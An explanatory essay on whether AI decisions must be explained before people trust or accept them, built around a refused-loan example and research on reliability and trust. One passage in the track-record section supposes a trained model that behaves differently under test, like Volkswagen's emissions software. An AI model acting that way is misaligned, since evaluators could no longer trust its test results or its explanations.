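# Explanation as a condition of trust in AI decisions

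## What explaining, justifying and trusting a decision mean

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. Many people think nobody should trust or accept such a decision without an explanation. Computer scientists have built a research field around that demand, legislators have written parts of it into law, and some philosophers reject it. Much of the disagreement arises because "explanation" covers several answers to the question "why?", "trust" covers several attitudes, and the demand contains three separate claims.

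### A refused loan

A woman applies online to a finance company for a property loan of $71,000, to be repaid over 480 months. She earns $3,069 a month, has no co-applicant and has a good credit history. The figures come from a scenario in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021). The company runs her details through a model, which returns "No", and sends her the result in an electronic message. She asks why. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

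One reply is that the algorithm produced a "no". *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) compares that reply to a parent's "Because I said so": it appeals to authority and gives no insight into what happened. A better reply has to pick a kind of answer, and *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which tells much the same story of a bank client, raises exactly that issue. The company could give her at least four:

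- How the model computes. It turns her details into numbers, combines them and returns a score, and the company refuses everyone whose score falls below a cut-off.
- Which facts about her mattered. Credit history mattered most, then the size of the loan, then her income; gender came last.
- What would have changed the result. Had she asked for $60,000, say, the model would have returned "Yes".
- Why the company's rule is fair. The company does not lend people more than they can repay, since a default harms the borrower too, and it holds everyone to the same limit.

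The applicant learns nothing about her own case from the account of the computation, because it is true of every applicant. The ranking of facts, which comes from the same 2021 scenario, is about her, but it shows only how much each fact mattered, not whether it helped or hurt her application. Credit history ranks first and hers is good, so she still cannot tell what counted against her.

The $60,000 answer is a counterfactual explanation. Stefan Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, describes this type as identifying the smallest change that would flip the output, under a chosen measure of distance. One measure might point her to a smaller loan and another to a higher salary. Still, this is the answer she can act on, which is partly why people say they want explanations. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) wanted them to learn how to raise a credit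 score, to find discrimination and to contest a result. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Another pointed out that a good explanation might show there was no reason to appeal.

The computation, the ranking and the counterfactual are all explanations, meaning accounts of how or why a decision came about. The answer about fairness is a justification, an account of why a decision is right or acceptable, whatever its cause. Amadeus Brandes (2026) makes the same distinction in *Record Sufficiency*, but *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, so that a decider who justifies a decision has also explained it. The loan case supports keeping the two separate. The company could show that $71,000 is too much for her income without knowing what the model did with her application, and an engineer could trace the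 whole computation without showing that the refusal was right.

Justifications also commit the people who give them. *The Case Against Explainability* draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues that a reason for a decision is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. If the company tells this applicant that her loan is too large for her income, it commits itself to applying the same reason to the next applicant.

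In practice, explanation and justification are mixed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, on what a justification must contain. Under these guidelines, the company must explain how it builds a profile of the applicant and justify treating the kinds of data it uses as relevant.

### Motivating and normative reasons

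A judge convicts a man of fraud because the man once humiliated the judge's brother. The documents before the court prove the fraud, but the judge has hardly looked at them.

The verdict is right, and the documents are a normative reason for it. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not the decider acted on it. The grudge is the judge's motivating reason, the one he acted on. If he writes an opinion that discusses only the documents, it will justify the verdict well but give a false explanation of why he reached it.

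Even if the man is guilty, the judge's reasons for convicting him matter, partly because they affect how the judge will treat the next defendant. A judge who relies on the documents will acquit when they are weak, while one who acts from a grudge might still convict. Knowing a judge's motivating reasons therefore tells people something about other cases that they can't learn from a correct verdict alone. This is one source of the idea that people need to know a decider's motivating reasons before they trust it.

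*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* notes that many people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, but that we do not generally count these rationalisations as adequate explanations. American courts apply a similar standard to government agencies. Brandes reports that the Supreme Court in 2020 limited review to the grounds an agency invoked when it acted, and that it treats new reasons given later with suspicion.

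Unlike the judge, a loan model probably does not act on considerations. But some inputs change its output and others do not, so we can still ask which ones produced a decision. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. If a company tells an applicant that she was refused because of her income when the deciding factor was her postcode, it has given an unfaithful explanation, as the judge did, even if nobody there meant to.

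### Written rules and trained models

Suppose the company used no AI and had one written rule, to refuse any loan above twenty times the applicant's monthly income. She earns $3,069 a month, so her limit would be $61,380, and the company would refuse the $71,000 she asked for. A clerk could explain almost everything about this decision from the rule. It depended on the loan and the income, and she would have succeeded by borrowing $61,380 or less, or by earning at least $3,550 a month. The clerk could not tell from the rule whether it was fair, because it gives no reason for choosing twenty. For most of the twentieth century, AI systems also followed explicit rules written by programmers. *Can We Trust AI to Make Decisions?* notes that such a system could account for a decision by listing the rules that prompted it.

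Engineers make a trained model differently. They collect records of past borrowers' details and whether each borrower repaid. They choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program then adjusts the parameters, usually in small steps, so that the formula's predictions better fit the recorded outcomes. This fitting determines how much income and neighbourhood each count, and no person chooses those weights.

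The result is often opaque, which means that people cannot follow the route from input to output. According to Buijsman, this is because the individual calculations have no easily understandable meaning and because there are far too many of them to follow, with up to a trillion parameters in the largest models. The people who designed the model can hardly follow it better than the applicant can. Training alone does not make a model opaque, but a model becomes opaque as its formula grows. If a program searched the records for the single best multiple of income and the result was twenty, a clerk could read that as easily as the rule on paper.

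A system is explainable if people can get an understandable explanation of its outputs. Noema's *AI Must Explain Itself* describes researchers pursuing explainability by building both models that are more transparent in themselves and models that can explain their own reasoning. A system can be partly explainable and still opaque. On Buijsman's account, a ranking of factors or a counterfactual can correctly represent part of a model's behaviour without making the model as a whole any easier to follow. Noema says the field aims to let users "understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage" AI systems, and the word "appropriately" matters because trust can be misplaced.

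### Reliance, trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

In her first year with the model, a loan officer at the finance company follows its scores because they usually turn out well, but she works through every tenth file by hand. She relies on the model, meaning that she acts on the expectation that it will work, but she does not yet trust it. Trust is reliance plus something more, which is good will on some accounts and a readiness to stop checking on others.

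In her second year she stops pulling files, so she trusts the model at least in the sense that she no longer checks it. She doesn't know that a software update has begun to feed it last year's incomes, and that it is rejecting people who could repay. She trusts a model that is not trustworthy, meaning that it does not deserve trust.

A model can deserve trust even when people don't accept its decisions. Acceptance is a person's willingness to go along with a decision, including an unfavourable one. After an auditor finds the fault and the company repairs it, the model predicts repayment well and treats similar applicants alike. The woman who wanted $71,000 applies again and is refused, this time correctly, but she complains to the regulator. A busy applicant, on the other hand, may accept a refusal from a bad model because there is another lender across the street.

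People who say in a survey that they "trust" a system could be reporting any of these attitudes, and their answers would not establish that the system deserves trust.

### Three claims inside one demand

"It should explain itself before we trust it" can mean that people are justified in trusting an AI decision only if there is an explanation. This is a claim about evidence, and it could be true even if everybody ignored it. The sentence can also mean that people in fact accept decisions only when someone gives them reasons. Experiments can test this second claim, which may hold for some decisions and not for others. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* said they would see no need for an explanation in some cases, such as when they would not ask a human for one.

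The remaining claim is that people are morally owed reasons for a decision, whether or not they would accept it without them. In *Explanation*, Dowek (2023) gives the example of a clerk who refuses a customer a loan. The clerk ought to explain, he argues, because the customer wants to know which rules led to the refusal (transparency), because she can then improve her application (agency), and because an explanation treats her as a rational being on the clerk's own level (dignity). The customer is still owed an explanation when the clerk hands the decision to a computer.

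Each claim could be true while the other two are false. Suppose lending conditions change so fast that past results are little help in predicting next year's, and only someone who sees what the model relies on can tell whether it will keep working. Trust without an explanation would then be unjustified. But applicants might still take their refusals calmly, and a private lender might owe them no more explanation than a person owes someone whose business offer he declines.

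Even if a model's twenty years of audited results in stable conditions justified trust on their own, and a lender still owed strangers nothing, applicants could be angry at an unexplained refusal and calm down on hearing almost any reason. The acceptance claim would then be true as a fact about how people react.

Suppose the model's record is just as good and applicants don't care whether they are told its rules. If Dowek is right, the company still wrongs the woman by not telling her the rules it applied, even though she never complains.

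The claims also require different kinds of explanation. If the aim is justified trust, the explanation has to be faithful, but it could go to an auditor and never reach the applicant. If the aim is only acceptance, a soothing falsehood might work as well as the truth. If the applicant is owed reasons, she has to receive them in a form she can understand, and giving her false ones would wrong her further.

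### Kissinger and Schmidt on unexplained results

The demand for reasons is older than the present concern with AI. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give "statements of reasons" to applicants they turn down. Machine learning added the prospect of decisions for which nobody could give reasons.

Henry Kissinger (2018), a former US secretary of state, brought that prospect to a wide public early on in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay for The Atlantic. He recalled hearing a talk about a program that taught itself the board game Go, and worried that AI might produce results nobody intended, change how people think and what they value, or reach its intended goals but "be unable to explain the rationale for its conclusions". He imagined a driverless car that must kill either a grandparent or a child.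 If challenged to explain its choice, he thought, a truthful car would probably reply "I don't know", because it follows mathematical rather than human principles, or "You would not understand", because it was trained to act rather than to explain.

Kissinger returned to the theme in *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 article in The Atlantic written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The article describes driverless cars that sometimes edge forward at a red light as impatient drivers do, though none of the driving rules they were given suggests it. It also compares AI to the oracle at Delphi, which left people to interpret its messages. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt likened AI to a teenager who cannot explain why he did something. *Genesis*, a later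 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the technology consultant Craig Mundie, warns of "a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". Publishers Weekly's review, *Genesis* (2024), quotes that line and faults the book for offering little evidence and much speculation.

These texts do not quite say that nobody should trust a decision without an explanation. The 2018 essay is mainly about what becomes of people who can no longer interpret the world they live in. One example from the 2021 lecture even suggests that trust without an explanation can be reasonable. Schmidt praised halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with the help of AI, and Kissinger objected that they knew it worked but not why. Yet laboratory tests can show whether a drug kills bacteria, even if nobody understands how the model picked it out.

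In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal, the three men came closest to taking a position on trust. They wrote that trust in AI requires more accurate and safer machines, aims that match human goals, and accountability for the people in charge. They did not list explanation as a requirement, but they added that even as systems grow more trustworthy, people will still need simple ways to understand and challenge their outputs.

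## Whether justified trust requires an explanation

The claim that people are justified in trusting an AI decision only if there is an explanation rests on a short argument:

1. We should trust a system only if we have grounds to think it trustworthy.
2. If the system is opaque, only an explanation can supply those grounds.
3. So we should not trust an opaque system without an explanation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The argument is about whether trust is deserved, whereas the Australian government aimed to raise trust when it published a policy on its own use of AI in September 2024. The policy noted that public trust in AI was low and recommended making the use of AI explainable to the public. *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a Philosopher's Zone radio interview with the philosopher Sam Baron, discusses the policy.

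### The two premises

The first premise is less problematic. A lender that hands its decisions to a model without any reason to think the model works is reckless, even if the model turns out to be good. Truong, Puranam and Testlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that trust may have to come before explanation, because explanation is sometimes impossible. People may often have to trust a system without an explanation, but having no alternative is not evidence that the system works.

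Some philosophers would loosen the first premise in another way. They would say a loan officer is justified in believing a reliable model's scores simply because the model is reliable, even if she has never seen a test result. But she would still need the test results to defend the model to a regulator.

The second premise is much stronger because of the word "only". Explanations clearly supply some grounds. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a technique called Qualitative Input Influence, which measures how much each input affects a model's output. Their example is Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam with $14,000 in capital gains. A model classified him as having a low income, which was surprising because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. One might suspect that the model had classified him this way because of his country of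 origin. The technique showed that his marital status, relationship and education had influenced the classification most.

The finding removes a particular suspicion about the model, but it doesn't establish that Mr X has a low income. Somebody would have to check that against his tax return. Anyone who checks enough tax returns against the model's outputs will learn how often it is right without knowing anything about marital status.

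Durán and Pozzi add that people also need a reason to trust the explanation. Engineers often explain an opaque model with a second, simpler program that represents what the first one does. But the second program might be biased, leave out something important, or be built to suit its makers' interests. A third program could explain the second, but then people would need a reason to trust the third. At some point they have to accept a program either because they have examined or tested it themselves, or on faith. If testing can be enough to justify trust in an explanatory program, it is hard to see why it could never be enough for the model that makes the decisions.

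Scientists already accept results they cannot trace. According to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a calculation many times with random inputs, even though some were inscrutable in practice. The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity" for this. Physicists could still compare some of the results with experiments.

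### Baron's reply

Baron (2025) attacks the second premise most directly, in *Trust, Explainability and AI*. He argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require an explanation. He agrees that some kinds plausibly do, but argues that these are not appropriate for AI.

To rely on a program that diagnoses diseases, users need to know how often it is right and whether it stays accurate for patients in Australia and Europe as well as in America. They can measure both by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, without examining how the program works.

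A critic could reply that we rely on cars we don't understand only because some engineer understands them. Baron answers this in the interview with an imaginary case. You find an alien object in a field, and it gives you recipes. You try them and find over time that it is extremely good at suggesting food you like. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle. Baron thinks it is perfectly fine to rely on it, because its past performance supports an inference about the next recipe. He says an explanation would make relying on it easier but isn't required.

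Baron then distinguishes seven accounts of trust itself, which he sorts into moderate and strong. On one moderate account, to trust something is to rely on it and stop asking whether you should. On another, it is to give something discretionary authority, much as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. The client predicts that the lawyer will act in a certain way and also thinks the lawyer ought to. People can have a similar expectation of a car under warranty, but they should blame the manufacturer if the car fails.

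Baron thinks the moderate kinds of trust do not need an explanation. Users have some choice about whether to stop questioning a system, and may stop for a practical reason, since constant doubt would make the system useless. Evidence that the system has worked well over time makes it reasonable to stop questioning it, as with most of the technology people own.

On strong accounts, trusting someone also involves expecting them to act from certain motives. If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you expect her to do it out of good will, or because she takes your trust as a reason to do it. That expectation is reasonable only if you understand why she acts as she does. The same would hold for an AI system, so strong trust in AI would require an explanation. But Baron thinks that current systems have no minds capable of good will or moral commitment, and that people who trust them in this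 way are making a mistake.

His treatment of strong trust is sound within its limits, but it uses "explanation" in a broad sense. If you have watched your friend for ten years, you may know why she feeds the cat even though she has never told you. Even strong trust between people therefore seems to require knowing someone's motivating reasons, and being told them is only one way to find out.

The alien device is a more favourable case than most for reliance without an explanation. You taste each dish within the hour, a bad one spoils only a dinner, and your preferences change slowly. It takes years to find out whether a loan model's predictions were right, and its mistakes can make people lose their homes. Baron's case proves that an explanation is not always necessary for justified reliance, but it does not establish how much evidence a lender needs.

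### Fan's objection and Robertson's defence

Ning Fan replied to Baron in the same journal with *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson sides with Baron and argues that the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan allows.

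The strength of the objection depends on why opacity would disqualify a system. If the reason is that no record of performance could be good enough, the objection would apply equally to the inscrutable simulations that physicists used. If the reason is that deserving trust partly means being understandable, then the alien device does not deserve trust, even after a thousand excellent recipes. People can use the word that way, but calling something "untrustworthy" would then no longer imply that it is likely to fail.

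As Robertson puts it, Baron claims that we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis". An opponent does better to challenge that condition than to argue that opacity alone rules out trust. Mitchell, also writing in *Philosophy & Technology*, defends the similarly limited conclusion that opacity should not entirely prevent us from trusting AI, though there may be other reasons for caution.

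### Computational reliabilism and the comparison with drugs

Computational reliabilism is one account of what a sound basis for trust would be. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They can find out whether it is reliable from evidence outside the algorithm.

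Durán and Pozzi sort that evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, which covers error rates, the quality of the data and whether the tests suited the purpose. The second is scientific practice, such as whether developers trained a medical system on knowledge from reputable journals. The third is other researchers' scrutiny of the outputs before they accept them. A high score on one test therefore meets only part of the theory's requirements.

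They illustrate the last type of evidence with baricitinib, a drug that an AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified as a possible treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some groups of patients. The team using the system agreed and advised caution for those patients. The correction to the system's recommendation came from what doctors already knew about the drug, so nobody had to look inside the system to make it.

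Durán and Pozzi compare this process with the approval of a new medicine, which must pass pilot studies, controlled clinical tests and independent assessment by regulators before doctors can prescribe it. Regulators don't require a full account of how the medicine works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but only in 1971 did the pharmacologist John Vane work out that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. For seven decades doctors had good grounds to think that aspirin relieved pain, but no correct account of how. Halicin, the AI-discovered antibiotic that troubled Kissinger, was another, more recent case.

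The comparison shows that the second premise is false in its general form. People were justified in taking aspirin for headaches before its mechanism was explained in 1971, so trust in something opaque can be justified without an explanation.

The aspirin example also has limits as a model for AI. Aspirin is the same compound from year to year, while a company can change a lending model overnight. Drug trials compare patients who get the medicine with similar patients who don't, but many AI systems go into use without any such comparison. Learning the mechanism was valuable too. Because prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, Vane's discovery helped explain why aspirin can make the stomach bleed and gave doctors reason to expect the same problem from other drugs that work the same way.

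How reliable a system must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Durán and Pozzi count an algorithm as reliable if it consistently gives outputs of scientific value "more often than not". Taken literally, that standard would include a cancer test that was right 55% of the time, but no hospital should use such a test.

### Where a track record runs out

Duede (2022) denies that past reliability alone can justify scientists in relying on deep learning models, the large layered networks behind most current AI. That claim is too sweeping if it applies to every use, as the cases of the alien device and the aspirin show. But a good record is sometimes weak evidence, and in some of those cases an explanation would help.

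A model's record is evidence of how it will perform in similar conditions. Suppose the finance company's model has predicted repayment well for ten years in which house prices rose every year. If an analyst discovers that the model approves weak applicants whenever they are buying in a rising market, she can predict defaults when prices fall. The record alone would reveal the problem only after the borrowers had defaulted.

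Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that classified photographs of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They say that a judge could not properly sentence anyone on that basis, however accurate the network was. The reported accuracy could also be misleading. If the criminals' photographs came from one source and the others from another, the network might have learned to tell the sources apart, in which case it would fail on photographs taken in the street. An explanation that pointed to the lighting or the collars would reveal this problem, and so would a new test with photographs from a single source.

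Rare disasters raise a different difficulty. Durán and Pozzi imagine a system that is generally good at diagnosing cancer but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. Computational reliabilism still counts the system as reliable, and they ask whether doctors may go on relying on it as before. It takes many cases to show that such failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 cases without a failure are good evidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Equally good evidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 cases without a failure, and by then conditions may have changed.

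Some outcomes never enter the record. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the finance company, the model approves 6,000 of them, and 5,800 repay. The company knows it made 200 bad loans, but it doesn't know how many of the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent them the money. The woman who wanted $71,000 is one of those 4,000. An explanation might help by showing, for example, that the model refuses almost everyone from certain streets, which would give the company a reason to look again at those applicants. The company could also measure the error directly, at some expense, by lending to a few hundred refused applicants chosen at random and seeing how many repay.

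A system may also behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, so their excellent results did not show how much they polluted on the road. A trained model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Asking such a system to explain itself would be little use if its answers also changed under test. Settling the Volkswagen case took both a better test and an explanation. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust during ordinary driving, and regulators then pressed the company until it admitted what the software did.

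Durán and Pozzi add a more general limit, the "tyranny of the few". People rarely have all the evidence that bears on a system's reliability, so they give too much weight to the few indicators they do have. Durán and Pozzi recommend gathering as many and as varied indicators as possible. Explanations could be among them, so a weaker version of the second premise still holds: when tests are limited or unlike the conditions of use, an explanation can supply grounds for trust that the test record does not. How much it supplies depends on whether it is faithful.

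### What it means for explanation to foster trust

Even if an explanation is only one of several possible grounds for trust, it might still increase justified trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) try to state exactly what that would involve, using the example of a doctor who works with a medical AI system.

They understand trust as reliance without monitoring. A doctor monitors a system when she checks its outputs, for instance by discussing them with colleagues or looking for errors in the data. The less she checks while still relying on the system, the more she trusts it. They find the same idea in the 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio, in which the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that ever tighter control of institutions expresses a lack of trust in them.

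A doctor might stop checking for bad reasons, so Ferrario and Loi build up the kind of trust worth having in steps:

- The doctor believes that the system is trustworthy, which they treat as meaning reliable.
- Her belief is justified by evidence of that reliability.
- The system's actual reliability causes her belief, so that she would not have held it if the system had been bad. They call trust that meets this condition "warranted".
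- Because of this belief, and not for some other reason, she monitors the system less.

On their definition, explainability fosters trust if and only if it helps justify and cause the belief, and the belief leads her to check less than she would have without the explanation.

The last step excludes a doctor who has read of a system's excellent results in a journal but whose hospital gives him no opportunity to check it. He has a justified belief and does no monitoring, but he would monitor if he could. The justification step excludes a doctor who stops checking because a new feature displays summary statistics about the training data. Ferrario and Loi combine belief and monitoring to describe four doctors:

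| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a justified belief that the system is trustworthy** | A trained doctor who has used it many times and studied its errors | A careful doctor who thinks it works well under supervision |
| **Has no such belief** | An enthusiast who goes by colleagues' praise or a pleasant interface | A sceptic who started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

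Only the trained doctor trusts the system in the full sense. The enthusiast behaves the same way day to day, so an observer who measured only how often each of them checked the system could not tell them apart.

Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability is unlikely to satisfy their definition for the doctor's own trust in the system. An explanation of an output does not show how often the system is right, and tests can show that without an explanation. They say it would be a mistake to treat an explainable model tested on little data as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in a much larger and more varied set of cases. More importantly, a doctor who studies an explanation to see whether an output makes sense is monitoring the system, so if trust means checking less, she is not trusting the system while she does that.

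They consider the reply that engineers can use explanations to find and remove faults before doctors see the system. That may well improve the system, but it is then the tests of the improved system that justify the doctor's trust, and how the engineers found the faults makes no difference to her. The reply deserves a little more credit than they give it. Where the tests are limited, for the reasons above, the fact that engineers looked for and removed bad shortcuts is some evidence about cases the tests did not include.

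### The patient's trust in the doctor and the system

Patients, unlike doctors, have to trust a doctor who is using an AI system. Ferrario and Loi call this pair the "AI-user dyad" and think explainability can plausibly support the public's trust in it.

In their example, an experienced dermatologist uses an AI system to help examine a skin lesion, and disagrees with it about whether the lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then uses a method that highlights the parts of the image that contributed most to the system's prediction, and sees that they are far from the lesion. He concludes that the system has probably made a mistake and follows his own judgement. The explanation doesn't make the system itself more reliable, but it makes the doctor and the system more reliable together, so his patient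 has better reason to accept the diagnosis without checking it.

This leads to what Ferrario and Loi call an apparent paradox, in which the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some AI users not to trust AI fully. The contradiction disappears once we distinguish the patient's trust in the doctor and the system together from the doctor's trust in the system alone.

They also give a reason why explanations may matter more for the doctor and system together than for the system alone. Hospitals can test a system on large collections of images, but it is harder to collect data on how each doctor performs with it. Patients are also unlikely to see such data because it could damage the doctor's reputation. Knowing that the doctor can examine the system's reasoning gives patients an indirect sign of reliability.

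Whether it is a good sign depends on what doctors do with explanations. Suppose the system alone would misclassify 100 of 1,000 lesions, and explanations prompt the dermatologist to overrule it 60 times. If the system was wrong in 40 of those cases and right in 20, the pair makes 80 mistakes. If it was wrong in only 20 and right in 40, the pair makes 120, and the patients would have been better off with the system alone. Explanations help only when more than half of the changes they prompt are corrections. A plausible explanation can also do harm by persuading a doctor to accept a wrong output that he would otherwise have questioned. Ferrario and Loi's argument is conceptual, as they acknowledge, so experiments are needed to determine how often each happens.

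### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Ferrario and Loi's difficulty about monitoring also arises under another account of trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats trust as putting questions about a thing's reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts her rope does not wonder halfway up the cliff whether it will hold. The account fits machines well because it does not require the trusted thing to care about the person trusting it. It is also one of the moderate kinds that Baron thinks appropriate for AI.

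*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that an explanation is useful only if the person who receives it reflects on it critically, while trusting the system requires that person to stop questioning it. Organisations that want their staff to do both are therefore asking for incompatible attitudes. On this view, a hospital that gives its doctors an explanation with every output and also tells them to trust the system has given them contradictory instructions.

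Questioning an output conflicts with trusting it when one person has to do both at the same moment, but less so when the questioning comes first. A climber can inspect her rope on the ground, and a loan officer can study how a model works for a month before she starts to use it. The danger is that she never checks the model again. The officer who stopped pulling files in her second year had good grounds for trusting the model at the time, but she missed the update that later made it unreliable.

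*Attitudinal Tensions* also suggests giving the two jobs to different people. This is close to Ferrario and Loi's solution, in which the doctor questions and the patient trusts. At the finance company, auditors would keep examining the model for as long as it is in use so that loan officers don't have to, and the explanations would be for the auditors.

### Whether "trust" is the right word for machines

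Some philosophers think this discussion starts from a mistake, because nobody can properly trust a machine. *Caveat Usor* (2023) describes this as a dispute between "trust enthusiasts", who want developers to build trustworthy AI so that we can trust it, and the many philosophers who reject that way of talking.

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues against the enthusiasts that we can rely on AI systems but not trust them. The argument draws on several accounts of trust between people. For Annette Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their good will rather than on their dependable habits. Russell Hardin held that trust includes a belief that the other person's interests encapsulate one's own. On another account, I rely on you when I predict that you will do something and trust you when I judge that you ought to. AI systems have habits, in a sense, but no good will or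 interests, and they cannot have duties.

People's reactions to failure support the distinction. Durán and Pozzi point out that a patient can feel betrayed by a doctor and demand an apology, whereas it would be odd to feel betrayed by a light bulb. Some critics also worry that talk of trusting AI lets developers shift moral responsibility onto something that cannot bear it.

*Making Trust Safe for AI* (2023) replies that some prominent arguments against speaking of trust in things that are not agents are inconclusive, and that the critics have overlooked distrust. If only agents can properly be trusted, it is harder to say that we distrust a machine. Yet a patient who says she distrusts a diagnostic program seems to be saying something sensible, and something more than that she doesn't use it. The reply has some force, though a critic could translate her remark as "I don't think anyone should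 rely on that program" with little loss of meaning.

A related dispute concerns science, where researchers constantly depend on results they cannot check themselves. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this normally works because scientists trust one another as people who can take responsibility for what they do. An AI system cannot take responsibility, so scientists can rely on it but not trust it, and because it is opaque they rely on it blindly. She holds that someone must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind the system's classifications. Peters agrees that science needs trust between responsible people but denies that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility for an AI system. He says Koskinen overlooks that humans are similarly opaque. An experienced radiologist may be unable to explain how she recognises a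 tumour, but her colleagues still hold her responsible for the diagnosis.

Replacing "trust" with "rely on" throughout would not rescue the argument for explanation. The second premise would become the claim that only an explanation can give us grounds for relying on an opaque system, and the aspirin example counts against that just as much. The choice of word matters more to the question of whom an explanation should be about. Baron says that once we consider the people who design, sell and use a system, strong trust becomes appropriate again, but in those people. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, likewise concludes that we should make the social and technical setting of AI worthy of trust, rather than just the artefact. The woman who wanted $71,000 may reasonably want to know whether the finance company's managers care about treating applicants fairly,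 and why they chose this model, which she could not learn from even a perfect account of the model's calculations.

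## Whether people accept decisions more readily when reasons are given

Suppose the finance company explains its refusal to the woman who wanted $71,000. She might say in a survey that she trusts the model. She might accept the refusal without appealing. She might think the company treated her fairly and appeal anyway. If a loan officer sees the model's recommendation before making the decision herself, the explanation could also change what she does. Ideally the officer would follow the recommendation when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is correct reliance.

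Stated trust, acceptance, perceived fairness and correct reliance can change in different directions, but many studies measure one and draw conclusions about another. Research on AI usually measures stated trust because questionnaires are cheap. Experiments on people who have actually been refused a loan or lost a benefit are much rarer.

People sometimes accept decisions without being given reasons. In the best-known experiment on the subject, 15 of 40 people who heard no reason still let a stranger go ahead of them. Reasons are therefore not necessary for acceptance, but the weaker claim that they make it more likely needs evidence.

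### The photocopier study

That experiment comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter sat in a university library in New York, within sight of the copying machine. Whenever someone put papers on the machine, the experimenter walked over and asked to use it first, to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which is an empty reason, since nobody wants a copier for anything else. The rest heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more. The numbers who agreed were:

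| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| **Large favour** | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script. If the favour is small and the request sounds as if it includes a reason, they agree without taking in the reason. They start to pay attention when agreeing would require some effort.

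Popular accounts tend to report the result for the small favour and omit the result for the large one. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a news story and a business book that cite the study and present "because" as a magic word. He also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation. But a refused loan is much more like the large favour, where the empty reason made no difference.

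Neither row is strong evidence. The famous effect is the difference between nine people agreeing and fourteen. Gelman puts it at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points on the difference. The advantage of a real reason for the large favour was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

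Gelman found only one attempt to repeat the study, and it did not reproduce the result. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also sent experimenters to copying machines, but varied the kind of reason they gave. In a first study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". In two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, reasons within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait, again did worse, this time against the original 1978 requests. Folkes concluded that people were paying attention to the content of the reason. Langer and her co-authors replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That position is reasonable, but far weaker than the lesson most readers have taken from their work.

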